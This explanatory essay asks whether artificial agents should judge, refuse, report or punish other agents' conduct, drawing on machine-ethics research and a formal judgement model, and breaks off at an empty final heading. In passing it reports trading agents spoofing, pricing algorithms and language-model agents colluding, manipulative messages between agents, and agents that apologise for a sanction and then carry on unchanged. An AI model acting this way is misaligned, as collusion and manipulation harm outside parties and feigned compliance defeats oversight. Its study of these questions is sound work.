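# Should artificial agents judge the ethics of other agents' conduct?

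## What it means for one artificial agent to judge another

An artificial agent is a program that perceives a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of goals, usually set by a person or a company. Many agents now act alongside agents that somebody else built, and some of what those other agents do may be dishonest, harmful or contrary to the values of the first agent's owner. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into programs, ask whether an agent should assess such conduct for itself, and what its owner should let it do with its judgment.

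In financial trading, for example, an investment fund may tell its trading agent to follow rules of responsible investment, such as avoiding arms manufacturers and not manipulating the market. The agent can check every share on offer against those rules if it knows the company's sector and environmental labels. The seller's conduct is harder to check. The seller may be an agent that fills the market with orders it means to cancel, which gives everybody else a false picture of demand (traders call this spoofing). Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ethics and autonomous agents* that a trading agent may apply the principles of responsible asset management to itself and still have no means of telling whether other agents follow them.

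In an early simulation, too, the ethical agents did not judge the agents they traded with. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, describes a small artificial market with ten agents per asset that placed random orders, eight other agents that speculated on price movements, and two that speculated within moral limits. The two ethical agents believed that the French utility EDF produces nuclear power and that Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment, carries an FSC label (a certificate for responsible forestry). The one whose portfolio the paper follows never traded EDF shares during the run and traded Legrand more than any other asset. The moral rules worked for choosing what to trade, but the ethical agents still dealt with whichever agent the order book matched them to. The paper leaves judging other agents to later work.

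### The basic terms

Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015) observe in *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* that most definitions of "agent" in the research literature are broad enough to cover people. The agents discussed here are programs like the fund's trader. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the choices.

A multi-agent system is several agents acting in a shared environment, like the buyers and sellers in the simulated market. They need not be rivals. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, contrast a coding system, where a planner, an executor and a reviewer serve one goal, with a market where each agent pursues its own profit whatever the market's operator intends. The reviewer also assesses what another agent did. If it finds fault, the developer who runs the system can rewrite the executor, whereas the fund cannot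 rewrite the seller's agent.

A value is something an agent's ethics treats as worth promoting, such as honesty or protecting the environment. According to ETHICAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), values come in degrees; a person can be more or less courageous, for example. Values can also conflict within one decision. In the simulated market, trading EDF counted as opposing the promotion of renewable energy but supporting the fight against climate change, so the agents' rules rated the trade both immoral and moral.

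A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, such as the ban on spoofing. A sanction is a penalty or reward that somebody gives an agent because of how it behaved. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competing language-model agents, and the sanction it uses is removal, after which the agent earns nothing.

Boissier and colleagues define trust as a disposition to cooperate with another agent. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, adopts a definition that includes risk, in which to trust is to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behaviour from the other. The fund's agent trusts another if it will let that agent sell shares on its behalf, knowing that it could lose money. Reputation is an assessment that agents share, including agents that have never dealt with the one being assessed. If three traders tell a newcomer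 that a certain seller spoofs, the newcomer has learned the seller's reputation. But according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent with a high overall reputation may still fall short of the trust that a particular high-stakes task requires.

### Breaking a rule and doing wrong

Checking whether an agent broke a rule is a narrower task than judging the ethics of its conduct. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* models this check as a function that takes the transcript of an agent's behaviour and returns 0 if the agent kept to the norms and 1 if it violated them. The paper assumes that this function is always correct, which a real checker would not be. Even a perfect checker would establish only whether the agent complied with the norms.

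Judging whether an act was right takes more than checking whether it broke a rule. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) distinguish a theory of the good from a theory of the right. The theory of the good contains the values and moral rules by which an agent calls actions good or bad. The theory of the right contains the ordered principles by which it weighs morality, desire and feasibility to decide which action is right. Their example is a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad under the theory of the good, but some philosophers accept that this child may steal.

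An act can also be wrong without breaking a rule. Boissier and colleagues describe an agent named RobinHood with a single principle, which approves an action only if it is feasible, the agent desires it and it is good under at least one moral rule. RobinHood can either give money to a poor peasant or court Marian. Courting Marian breaks no rule, but it is the wrong choice while the gift remains possible, because only the gift is good under a moral rule.

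Under one moral rule in the asset-management paper, it is wrong to sell so many shares at once that the order uses up every bid down to five percent below the recent average price. A trading agent needs the order book to check whether a seller broke this rule. To judge the seller, it would also need to know what the seller believed and what else the seller could have done, since a fund whose clients all want their money back the same afternoon may have no slower way to sell. It also needs a principle for deciding which action was right, such as Cointe and colleagues' example of taking the most profitable action that violates as few rules as possible. Under that principle, breaking a rule can be right if every alternative would have broken more rules.

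A judgement is therefore always relative to some ethics. Two funds that disagree about nuclear power can reach opposite verdicts on the same purchase of EDF shares without either making a mistake. ETHICAA cautions that a "value" inside a machine is a simplified, computable stand-in for what philosophers mean by the word, and that coding one in does not make the machine moral or ethical. When the fund's agent classes a seller's conduct as wrong, it has compared an observed action with values and principles that some person chose.

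### Four uses of a judgement

At a minimum, an agent keeps its judgement as a belief. The fund's agent records that a seller spoofed on Tuesday and adds this to a running summary of the seller's conduct. Although nobody else notices, Boissier and colleagues count judging as an action that can itself be morally assessed. For example, an agent might hold that it is bad to judge another on too few observations.

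The agent can also decline to cooperate, by refusing the trade or giving the task to another agent. Cointe and colleagues imagine a hedge fund whose policy is to work only with trading agents that behave ethically. Boissier and colleagues suggest that giving a task to an agent with a record of unethical conduct may itself be unethical. Refusal seems mild when one agent does it, since agents are normally free to choose their partners, but it is no longer mild when every agent in the market refuses the same seller.

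A third use of a judgment is to report it to fellow agents, the agent's own owner, or an authority that watches the market. Deciding when an agent should do this is hard even in small matters. ETHICAA describes an artificial assistant for people with diabetes that detects its patient about to eat a chocolate. If it alerts the doctor immediately, both patient and doctor will find it unbearable. If it lets minor lapses pass, someone has to decide at what point the danger is real.

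Finally, the agent can impose a penalty or get somebody else to impose one, who on a shared platform may be the operator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes capping the value of less trusted agents' transactions and making oversight of those agents mandatory. How much reporting an agent differs from punishing it depends on the system's rules. In the simplest mechanism that *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* considers, the system removes any agent that another agent reports, so reporting an agent also punishes it, and a false report does as much damage to its target as a true one.

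### The social dilemma

Other agents' conduct matters even to an agent that behaves well, because many shared activities are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. In the public goods game, a standard set-up in experiments on punishment, these gains and losses have numerical values.

Four players start with 20 tokens each. Each decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whoever paid in. If player *i* contributes *c<sub>i</sub>*, its final holding is

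20 − *c<sub>i</sub>* + (1.6 / 4) × (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>3</sub> + *c*<sub>4</sub>).

One token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the four players. The contributor gets 0.4 of a token back, so it loses 0.6, while the other three players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. The contributor's loss is the same whatever the others do, so a player that cares only about its own tokens puts in nothing.

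| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

If the other three players contribute everything, a free-rider ends with 44 tokens, compared with 32 if it had contributed too. If all four free-ride, each ends with 20, which is 12 fewer than if they had all contributed. Markets have a somewhat similar structure, since every trader benefits from prices that reflect real supply and demand, but each can gain by faking a few orders.

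The four uses of a judgement have different effects in this game. A belief about who free-rides changes no payoff until somebody acts on it. Refusing to play with the free-rider does change payoffs, if the rules allow it. If the three contributors play on without the free-rider at the same multiplier, their pot of 60 becomes 96 and each of them gets 32 again, while the free-rider is left with its 20 tokens. Telling others starts to matter when the free-rider looks for a new group. Keeping all 20 tokens gains a player 20 × 0.6 = 12, so a fine of more than 12 makes contributing the better choice, provided the player expects to pay it.

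All this assumes that the other players interpret a contribution of zero correctly. A player may have kept its tokens to pay a debt, and the token count alone would not show this.

### Where the question came from

For most of its history, machine ethics dealt with one agent at a time. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier write that the usual approaches assume a single moral agent acting on a moral recipient, and they expect cases in which several actors share responsibility to become more common. In research on trust between agents, programs did rate one another, but mostly on reliability, meaning whether the other agent would deliver what it promised.

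In a 2016 paper, Cointe and colleagues brought the two concerns together. They argued that an individual point of view may be enough for an agent that only has to act well itself, but that an agent must be able to judge another's ethics to decide whether to collaborate with it or punish it. They reviewed the existing designs and found none adequate for this purpose. Some designers had worked out in advance how the agent should avoid misconduct in every situation. Such an agent contains no explicit description of its ethics, so nobody can measure how far its ethics differs from another agent's. Programs that learned from experts' verdicts on example cases had a similar defect. Programs that translated a philosophical principle into logic could judge an option only by that principle. The most elaborate architectures could reason about explicit norms and justify their own decisions, but could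 not reason about the ethics of others. Cointe and colleagues proposed a formal model of judgement that an agent can apply to its own choices or to another agent's actions.

The work was part of Ethicaa, a project funded by the French national research agency that brought together computer scientists and humanities scholars. In the project's 2015 roadmap, Boissier and colleagues had already described what an ethically competent agent should be able to do. It should represent its own ethics and justify its decisions. It should also represent another agent's ethics, verify that the other agent follows it, judge that ethics by comparison, and take the judgement into account when it acts. According to the roadmap, agents should also be able to build a collective ethics, meaning a group's moral rules and principles for its joint actions, and to arbitrate between the group's ethics and their own.

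By 2018 the project had returned to the simulated market and given its trading agents the ability, missing until then, to assess how far another trader's past actions conformed to a given ethics. They could use the result to decide whether to trust that trader. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* fairly describes this model as a proof of concept, since the agents relied on a handful of values and beliefs that programmers had written out for them. The demonstration shows that an agent can carry out such judgments, but it is weak evidence that it would judge unfamiliar agents well.

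The reason for wanting an artificial agent that can judge others has not changed. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) write in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* that even if somebody managed to build an agent that was sure to take moral values into account, it would have to work with agents that may have other ethical preferences or ignore ethics altogether.

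### Agents of different owners on shared platforms

Language models have changed what such a judge would look like. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that classic agents worked from explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, whereas a language-model agent draws on the knowledge implicit in a trained network and deals with other agents in ordinary language. A designer can therefore state a norm in a sentence, which avoids most of the hand-coding that the Ethicaa agents needed. The agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, for example, receive their norms in their prompts and can report one another's actions. But ordinary language is ambiguous, and nobody can read a language model's values directly, as one could read a classic agent's rule base.

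Agents also have more occasions to judge one another than they once did. Lee and colleagues describe AI agents as changing from isolated personal assistants into networked actors, each pursuing its own or its user's interests under a platform's rules. Those rules set which actions an agent may take, what information it can see, how the platform settles conflicts and what happens after a violation. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments in which language-model agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market among themselves without being told to. They say that agent societies in the full sense, with large populations and sustained interaction, do not exist yet.

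Some agent designs already include a modest form of judgement. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes a personal firewall that inspects each incoming message before the agent acts on it. The firewall first checks the message's format. A quarantined language model then compares the content with the owner's policies, the sender's authority, existing relationships of trust and the norms of the group. For instance, if the norms for scheduling a meeting let agents explain the context in free text, the firewall guards against a sender that uses this text to manipulate or coerce.

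This kind of firewall relies on norms that somebody has agreed and configured beforehand, and these may not exist on the open internet. Lee and colleagues imagine independent agents that post content and negotiate transactions there over improvised channels, with no common protocol and no way to resolve disputes. A fund's trading agent that met a seller in that setting would have to rely on its own assessment of the seller and whatever other agents told it.

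## The arguments for and against giving agents this capacity

An owner who lets an agent act on its own judgment of unfamiliar agents gives up some control over how it treats them. Some reasons for accepting this loss justify only forming a belief about another agent or declining to deal with it. Reporting or punishing another agent needs a stronger justification, and most objections are strongest against these actions.

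### Doing wrong through another agent

Suppose a fund forbids its trading agent to spoof, and the agent hands a large sale to a broker's agent that spoofs to get a better price. The fund's agent has placed no false order, but it chose the broker, and its owner profits. The argument from delegation runs:

1. An owner's moral limits apply to what an agent gets done through others as well as to what it does itself.
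2. An agent cannot keep to those limits if it cannot assess the agents to which it delegates.
3. An agent that delegates should therefore be able to assess their conduct.

Boissier and colleagues' warning about delegation covers only agents *known* for unethical conduct. One could reply that an agent unable to judge others never knows which agents are unethical, and so does no wrong by delegating to them. But then a fund could avoid blame by building an agent that never checks how others behave, and people rarely accept that defence from one another. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame, counted asking for an act and supplying the means for it among the ways of becoming involved in someone else's wrong.

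A better reply is that the fund can vet brokers itself and give its agent a list. This works while the list is short and the brokers do the work themselves. It fails once an approved broker passes the order to a third agent, or once the fund's agent has to find partners that nobody at the fund has heard of. So the argument holds for agents that choose their own delegates, but it justifies only forming an opinion of another agent and choosing a different one.

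### Telling defectors apart

Cooperation exposes each partner to exploitation by the others. Kuipers argues that a society's ethics helps its members to be trustworthy and to recognise who else is. Kuipers also argues that when members lose trust, they cooperate less and their society has fewer resources.

The public goods game shows how well agents would have to tell cooperators from defectors. Suppose that each of the four players contributes either all 20 tokens or nothing. Every contribution then pays each player 8 tokens, and a free-rider also keeps its own 20. Let *r* be the chance that any one of a contributor's three partners contributes, and *s* the same chance for a free-rider's partners. Contributors do better on average only if

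8 + 24*r* > 20 + 24*s*, that is, *r* − *s* > 1/2.

If groups form at random, *r* equals *s* and free-riders keep their advantage of 12 tokens. Contributing earns more than free-riding only if contributors are over 50 percentage points more likely than free-riders to find contributing partners. Choosing partners can produce that gap only if contributors, or somebody who advises them, can tell the two kinds of player apart. Fines can also remove free-riders' advantage, but whoever imposes the fines has to know who the free-riders are.

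This argument proves less than it seems to, because cartels also need to identify defectors. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. The defector in that market was the algorithm that offered customers a better price. An agent that could detect only departures from its group's pattern would be well suited to a cartel. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the cooperation is worth sustaining, which an agent can check only if its theory of the good includes the interests of people outside the group.

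### Conduct that no monitor sees

Some misconduct never appears in any record that an authority monitors. Suppose a seller's agent privately proposes to the fund's agent that they spoof together. If the fund's agent declines, no false order enters the book, and the exchange's surveillance has nothing to find. The seller's agent can repeat the offer until another agent accepts. Only the agents involved witness such an act, so at least some agents must be able to recognise a breach of a norm for that norm to have much force.

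A critic might answer that the agent need only save the transcript for a person to judge later, which is right when the matter can wait. But an agent that trades all day produces more transcripts than anybody will read, and picking out the suspicious ones already requires a rough judgement. The agent also has to answer the proposal immediately. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* (2021) defends machines that make moral decisions when handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. By that test, the fund's agent should decide for itself how to answer the seller, and a person can decide on any punishment later.

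### Should machines reason about ethics at all?

Formosa and Ryan were replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, who reject the whole enterprise. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons about moral matters without real-time human input and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. Their case comes down to this:

1. Developers should give a machine moral reasoning only if nothing simpler will do the job.
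2. Safety features and restricted settings already prevent the harms that moral reasoning is supposed to prevent.
3. Developers should therefore build safe machines, and there should be a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

A lift, for instance, needs a door sensor but doesn't need a conscience. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Corti, a program that monitors emergency calls and flags likely heart attacks, is used in life-and-death situations, but the human operator makes the decision.

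They were writing about machines that govern their own conduct, and the argument from safety is much weaker when the task is to assess another agent's conduct. A sensor in one lift doesn't make the lift next door any safer. Formosa and Ryan use the example of a cash machine that always pays out the correct amount. It acts as honesty requires, but it contains no representation of honesty that it could apply to another cash machine. Similarly, a safe trading agent may never spoof and still be unable to recognise spoofing as wrong.

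A more serious alternative is to restrict the setting. For example, an exchange could admit only agents that it has vetted. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment", comparing it to a dishwasher, which keeps the washing inside a box. Formosa and Ryan answer that enclosing a technology gives up much of its benefit and still fails when something unexpected gets in. For a fund, the choice depends on how much it would lose by trading only with vetted agents.

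Part of the disagreement is about what the term "artificial moral agent" means. In a joint response by machine ethicists, Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) apply the term to any machine designed to avoid unethical consequences. Under that usage, the safe machines that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend are also artificial moral agents.

The two sides disagree more deeply about moral understanding. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car. The car's breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine will not start. They argue that judging such cases requires context, that every account of moral knowledge faces serious objections, and that moral judgement may require emotions, which machines lack. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car with no moral reasoning handles this case no better, because it cannot consider the danger to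 the woman. They suspect that only human beings need emotions to decide well. They also point out that people act despite moral disagreement, and that a self-driving car about to crash has to do something whether or not philosophers agree.

This last reply applies only partly to judging. A car about to crash cannot abstain, but a witness to doubtful conduct can usually suspend judgement. The fund's agent has to choose only when a seller makes it an offer, because it must then either trade or not. The need to choose therefore supports acting on an uncertain judgement when picking partners, but not reporting or punishing an agent under a standard that reasonable people dispute.

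The critique of artificial moral agents applies to all four uses of a judgement, but it is weakest where the agent, like Corti, passes its assessment to a person who decides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that even then, people who hand moral reasoning to machines may lose their skill at it. Formosa and Ryan accept this as a reason for caution. A compliance officer who reads only the cases an agent flags may in time stop noticing the others.

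### Contracts, law and records of reliability

A more practical objection is that agents can tell good partners from bad ones without judging their ethics. On this view, an owner needs other agents only to keep their agreements and obey the law. Contracts and statutes set out those obligations, and an agent's delivery record helps predict whether it will meet them, so ethical judgement would only make the assessment vaguer.

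Sometimes a change of rules makes judging unnecessary. Anagnou and Salge describe the race among high-frequency trading firms to react to prices first. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Any firm that held back would lose out to faster rivals, so condemning firms for racing would achieve nothing. Budish and colleagues, whose analysis Anagnou and Salge use, argue that the race would disappear if exchanges processed orders in frequent batches instead of continuously. A designer who wants agents to judge each other should first check whether a similar rule would remove the incentive for the conduct they would be judging.

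Experiments can test whether contracts sustain cooperation better than sanctions do, but neither contracts nor reliability records account for some harms to outsiders. A seller that spoofs may deliver every share on time, and its customers will rate it highly because the people it harms are other traders who never dealt with it. The members of a price-fixing ring may likewise be perfectly reliable towards each other. Reliability records miss such harms unless somebody makes the ethical decision to count them.

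The law covers spoofing, but Kuipers cites legal scholars who hold that most people are trustworthy more because they voluntarily follow social norms than because they fear penalties. This is weak evidence about programs, because it concerns people who grew up among those norms, and a program's owners may respond to little except penalties.

Researchers also disagree about what a good record can justify. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins hold that people rely on machines but do not trust them, since a broken machine disappoints its user but does not betray them. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why somebody acts. A hundred punctual deliveries justify the first kind of trust, but they are a poor guide to what a seller will do the first time delivery costs more than the penalty for failing. Knowing the seller's principles would help to predict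 that.

This objection is strongest against reporting and punishing other agents. Cointe and colleagues note that morals, unlike law, have no written rules, officials or explicit penalties, so an agent accused of a purely moral wrong has no text to consult and nobody to appeal to. The objection barely applies to choosing partners. A fund, for example, may refuse to buy shares in arms manufacturers even though making arms is legal.

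### Standing to blame

Blaming somebody involves more than concluding that they did wrong. Depending on the theory, it also takes resentment, a protest or a demand for an apology. Philosophers have recently given much attention to who is in a position to blame, which they call standing. Applied to programs, the objection runs:

1. Nobody may blame another without standing.
2. Standing requires commitment to the values against which the other offended.
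3. A program has no such commitment.
4. A program therefore may not blame, and nobody should build one to do so.

The premise about commitment comes from Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*. In his example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner, Ira. A friend, Julius, sees this and says nothing because it is not his place, though he is entitled to be indignant in private. Another friend, Keegan, treats his own partner the same way, and Todd argues that Keegan is not entitled even to private indignation. Keegan can still correctly judge that Ian is blameworthy, because Todd separates that judgment from the feeling of blame, and a lack of standing affects only the feeling and its expression.

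Some philosophers doubt that standing varies between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold, in effect, that everybody has it, including hypocrites and meddlers. Someone could accept this view about people and still doubt that software has standing.

A more promising reply is that the agent acts on its owner's standing, much as a lawyer's letter conveys a client's complaint. The owner's record then matters, so a fund whose own traders spoof is badly placed to send out an agent that denounces spoofing. Complicity also matters, since an agent that told another to finish a job by noon no matter what can hardly condemn the shortcuts that followed.

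Yaure argues in *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* that challenging a critic's standing starts a dialogue that can bring the two sides to a shared understanding of the alleged wrong. If this dialogue is why standing matters, a system could preserve much of that value by letting the accused reply, even when the accuser is a program.

The accused agent may not be a fit target for blame either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, only a being that can reflect, deliberate and decide can be blameworthy. A mosquito can't do this, though people still have good reason to keep mosquitoes out. Formosa and Ryan consider machines that are fully, partly or not at all responsible for what they do. When a machine is not responsible, they blame its developer, owner or user, and warn that people tend to blame the robot instead. A report about a spoofing program should therefore name whoever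 runs it, since that person can change it.

Moral standing has no bearing on a judgement that an agent neither voices nor acts on, and little on declining a partner, which is mostly self-protection. T. M. Scanlon's theory blurs the line between declining a partner and blaming one, because it holds that to blame somebody is to judge them blameworthy and to revise one's intentions and attitudes towards them accordingly. An agent that stops trading with a spoofer does something close to that. R. Jay Wallace objects that Scanlon's account "leaves the blame out of blame", and it would be odd if a fund needed moral standing to change brokers. When an agent reports another, its evidence matters more than its standing, because a report based on rumour may harm an innocent agent.

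The objection applies most strongly to punishment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia cautions that conclusions about blame do not automatically extend to sanctioning and punishing. A fine can deter without expressing reproach, as a library late fee does.

### Who authorised the agent to judge?

Even a fine that expresses no blame must come from someone entitled to impose it. The owner engaged the agent to trade, and the seller agreed to trade with it, but neither asked it to supervise anyone. If judging others requires a mandate and the agent has none, it oversteps its role whenever it judges them.

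Chaput and colleagues use a dilemma, taken from a database of moral problems, in which a smart home detects that somebody is smoking marijuana. The home can do nothing, alert the adults or alert the police. Many people who would accept a message to the adults would be appalled by a call to the police, although the home has detected the same thing in both cases.

People respect similar limits among themselves. Linda Radzik, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, remarks that neighbours and teachers hesitate to interfere with how a parent treats a child unless the wrong is severe. She also thinks that outsiders should hold back when their blame would interfere with the victim's own attempt at vindication. This could easily happen in a market, where a bystander's agent might get a cheat expelled just as the cheated trader is close to agreeing compensation, so that the trader is never paid.

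The best reply is that owners and platforms can grant the missing authority. A fund may turn down any seller it likes, so it can let its agent do the same, and an agent that tells its owner what it saw is doing its job. Reporting to a platform is legitimate if the members accepted reporting when they joined. Reporting to outside authorities is harder to justify and depends on what the agent's developer and owner allow. But owners can only grant powers they have, so a fund that has no right to fine a stranger cannot authorize its agent to do so, unless the platform's rules or an agreement between the parties provide for it. The objection still seems to me decisive against agents that appoint themselves to punish others.

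### Whether language models follow norms

Holding an agent to a norm it cannot follow makes little sense. Language models produce text by predicting what comes next, and a sceptic may say that they merely reproduce the traces of human norms in their training data, without following any norms themselves. If the sceptic is right, judging them by norms would be a mistake.

Anagnou and Salge reply that definitions based on human psychology prejudge the question. They look for norms in what groups do, and propose three tests:

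- **Regularity:** behaviour in the group becomes more alike.
- **Social maintenance:** the agents' reactions to one another keep the pattern going, or once did. This requires that the agents can affect each other and that each acts as if it had something at stake.
- **Multiple equilibria:** similar groups can settle on different patterns, as countries have settled on different sides of the road.

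Some well-known results fail these tests. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, language models often gave up a correct answer after reading that every other participant had given the same wrong one. The other participants were only text in the prompt, so nobody could react to the model's answer. Anagnou and Salge call this apparent obedience to a group norm an emulated regularity, meaning a human habit that the model reproduces without the social pressure that created it.

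In a naming game by Ashery and colleagues, the experimenters repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24, and each agent picked one of ten names. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The populations converged on a shared name, which varied between runs. So language models can sustain a norm, at least when the experimenters tell them what is at stake. It is less clear what they would treat as being at stake without such instructions. Bito and colleagues found that five of six models conformed more under social pressure, for example when their vote carried their name or counted towards a performance review.

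Language models can also be inconsistent in following a norm, even a trivial one that anyone can check by counting. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on normative competence in language models, reports that models followed a norm of writing at least three paragraphs 66 per cent of the time and a norm of writing at least seven sentences 52 per cent of the time. A single breach by a language-model agent is therefore weak evidence about its general character.

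The doubt about norms does not affect decisions to believe or refuse another agent, because a buyer can reject a faulty component without assuming it follows rules. The doubt does matter for punishment and for reports meant to deter. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve, then carry on as before. Removing such an agent still protects the others, and a fine may still influence its owner, but the agent itself has followed the norm only if its later actions change.

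### One morality for many agents

The last objection arises only when many agents judge at once. Many agents run on the same few models, and those that share a model will tend to reach the same verdicts. If they all refuse to deal with the same seller, the moral opinions a developer trained into the model have the effect of a law that nobody enacted. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that the consistency of machines, which defenders of the machines count as a virtue, is a public good only if the moral truths are known in advance.

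Some evidence suggests that interaction makes uniformity worse. Anagnou and Salge discuss a follow-up to the naming game in which Flint and colleagues gave agents two competing words and varied the population size. For large populations, they simulated agents using choice probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus settled on the same word, even in some cases where the other word would have been stable once established. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The agents amplified a slight shared preference by reacting to each other. Choosing between two words is very different from reaching a moral verdict, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect verdicts too.

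Defenders of judging agents can reply that agents built on the same model need not share the same ethics. Owners can give their agents different values, and some researchers want AI systems to follow the norms appropriate to their roles instead of one general set of preferences. This helps with values that somebody has written down, but less with preferences that nobody chose. Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between human-written and machine-written product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries, and the models favoured the machine-written versions more often than human raters did. A judging agent with that bias might favour sellers whose messages read like its own.

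If agents all judge alike, this does little harm until they act on their judgements. Then a seller refused by one agent is refused by all, and agreement between accusers is misleading. Suppose each judge wrongly condemns an innocent seller one time in ten. If three judges err independently, all three will condemn the seller one time in a thousand. If they run on the same model and see the same evidence, they may all make the same mistake, and all three could condemn the seller as often as one time in ten. A platform that punishes an agent after three matching reports should therefore find out whether the accusers share a model.

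## How an agent computes an ethical judgement

Whether two judges are likely to make the same mistake depends on how each reaches its verdicts. A judge may be a logic program that applies values and principles a person has written out, or a language model that reads an account of the conduct and replies with a verdict. This section starts with the logic program that Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier proposed in 2016, because a reader can check every step.

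### From a situation to a verdict

Cointe and colleagues divide the ethical judgement process (EJP) into four smaller processes and a shared vocabulary:

EJP = (AP, EP, GP, RP, O)

The vocabulary O lists the moral values the agent can refer to, such as honesty, and the grades it can give, such as "moral" and "immoral". The four processes run in the order awareness, evaluation, goodness, rightness. The model assumes a belief-desire-intention agent, a common design in which a program keeps separate records of the information it treats as true, its goals and the actions it has chosen.

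The awareness process AP = (B, D, SA) consists of the agent's beliefs B, its desires D, and a situation assessment function SA that updates both based on the state of the world. For example, a fund's trading agent might come to believe that a seller has cancelled 400 orders since the market opened, and desire to buy 10,000 shares by noon.

The evaluation process is EP = (A, A<sub>d</sub>, A<sub>c</sub>, DE, CE). A contains every action the agent knows, each with its conditions and consequences. From these, the function DE selects the desirable actions A<sub>d</sub>, and CE selects the feasible actions A<sub>c</sub>. An action is desirable if the agent wants to do it or wants its consequences.

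The agent first considers morality in the goodness process, GP = (VS, MR, A<sub>m</sub>, ME). Each value support in VS links an action in certain circumstances to a value, so that giving to someone who is poor supports generosity. Each moral rule in MR has the form (circumstances, object, grade), where the object is either an action, as in "killing a human is immoral", or a value, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good". The function ME applies the value supports and moral rules and returns the moral actions A<sub>m</sub>, which may include actions that the agent neither wants to nor can perform. Designers can write the rules in the style of different moral theories. A virtue ethicist would write general rules about values, and a professional body would write specific rules about actions, such as a rule that journalists must not favour advertisers.

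The last step is the rightness process, RP = (P, ≻, A<sub>r</sub>, EE, J). P is a set of ethical principles and ≻ is the agent's order of preference among them. The function EE tests each action against each principle and returns true or false. J then uses the order of preference to select the rightful actions A<sub>r</sub>.

An agent can use this process to choose its own next action or to judge what another agent has done. When judging, it checks whether the observed action is in A<sub>m</sub>, which makes it moral, and in A<sub>r</sub>, which makes it rightful. The orphan's theft of an apple could be rightful without being moral.

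### The murderer at the door

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the rightness process with a case that Benjamin Constant used against Kant. A fugitive is hiding in a householder's home. His pursuer, who means to kill him, asks the householder where he is and threatens to kill the householder too if he will not cooperate. The householder has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants to avoid trouble with the pursuer. He can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and he knows three principles:

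- **P1:** Do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire favours it.
- **P2:** Avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- **P3:** Satisfy the doctrine of double effect. This allows an action with a bad effect if the action itself is good or neutral, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a sufficiently grave reason to permit it.

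| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | true | false | true |
| Lie | true | false | false |
| Refuse to answer | true | true | true |

All three actions pass P1 because a moral rule supports each one. Telling the truth fails P2 because it helps a murderer, and lying fails it because it breaks the rule against lying. Lying presumably also fails P3 because a lie is bad in itself, whatever its purpose.

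The householder ranks P3 first, then P2, then P1. As Chaput and colleagues explain, such an agent discards the actions that fail its most preferred principle, then moves on to the next principle until one action remains. Lying fails P3 and telling the truth fails P2, so only refusing remains. If the agent stopped at P3, telling the truth and refusing would be equally right, and it would face a dilemma.

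Refusing passes all three principles, so it would be chosen however they were ranked. The result is harder to accept if the householder cannot refuse, perhaps because his silence would give the fugitive away. Telling the truth then ranks above lying in every order, since both actions pass P1 and fail P2, but only telling the truth passes P3. The householder would hand over the fugitive, which is the sort of conclusion that Constant held against Kant.

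The result depends on the table's entry that telling the truth satisfies the doctrine of double effect, not on a fault in the program's logic. A person could dispute that entry by denying that the householder's own safety is a grave enough reason to permit the fugitive's death. If the designer changed the entry to "false", telling the truth and lying would tie. The model's great merit is that critics can find the entry they disagree with.

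### How Robin Hood comes to give to Paul

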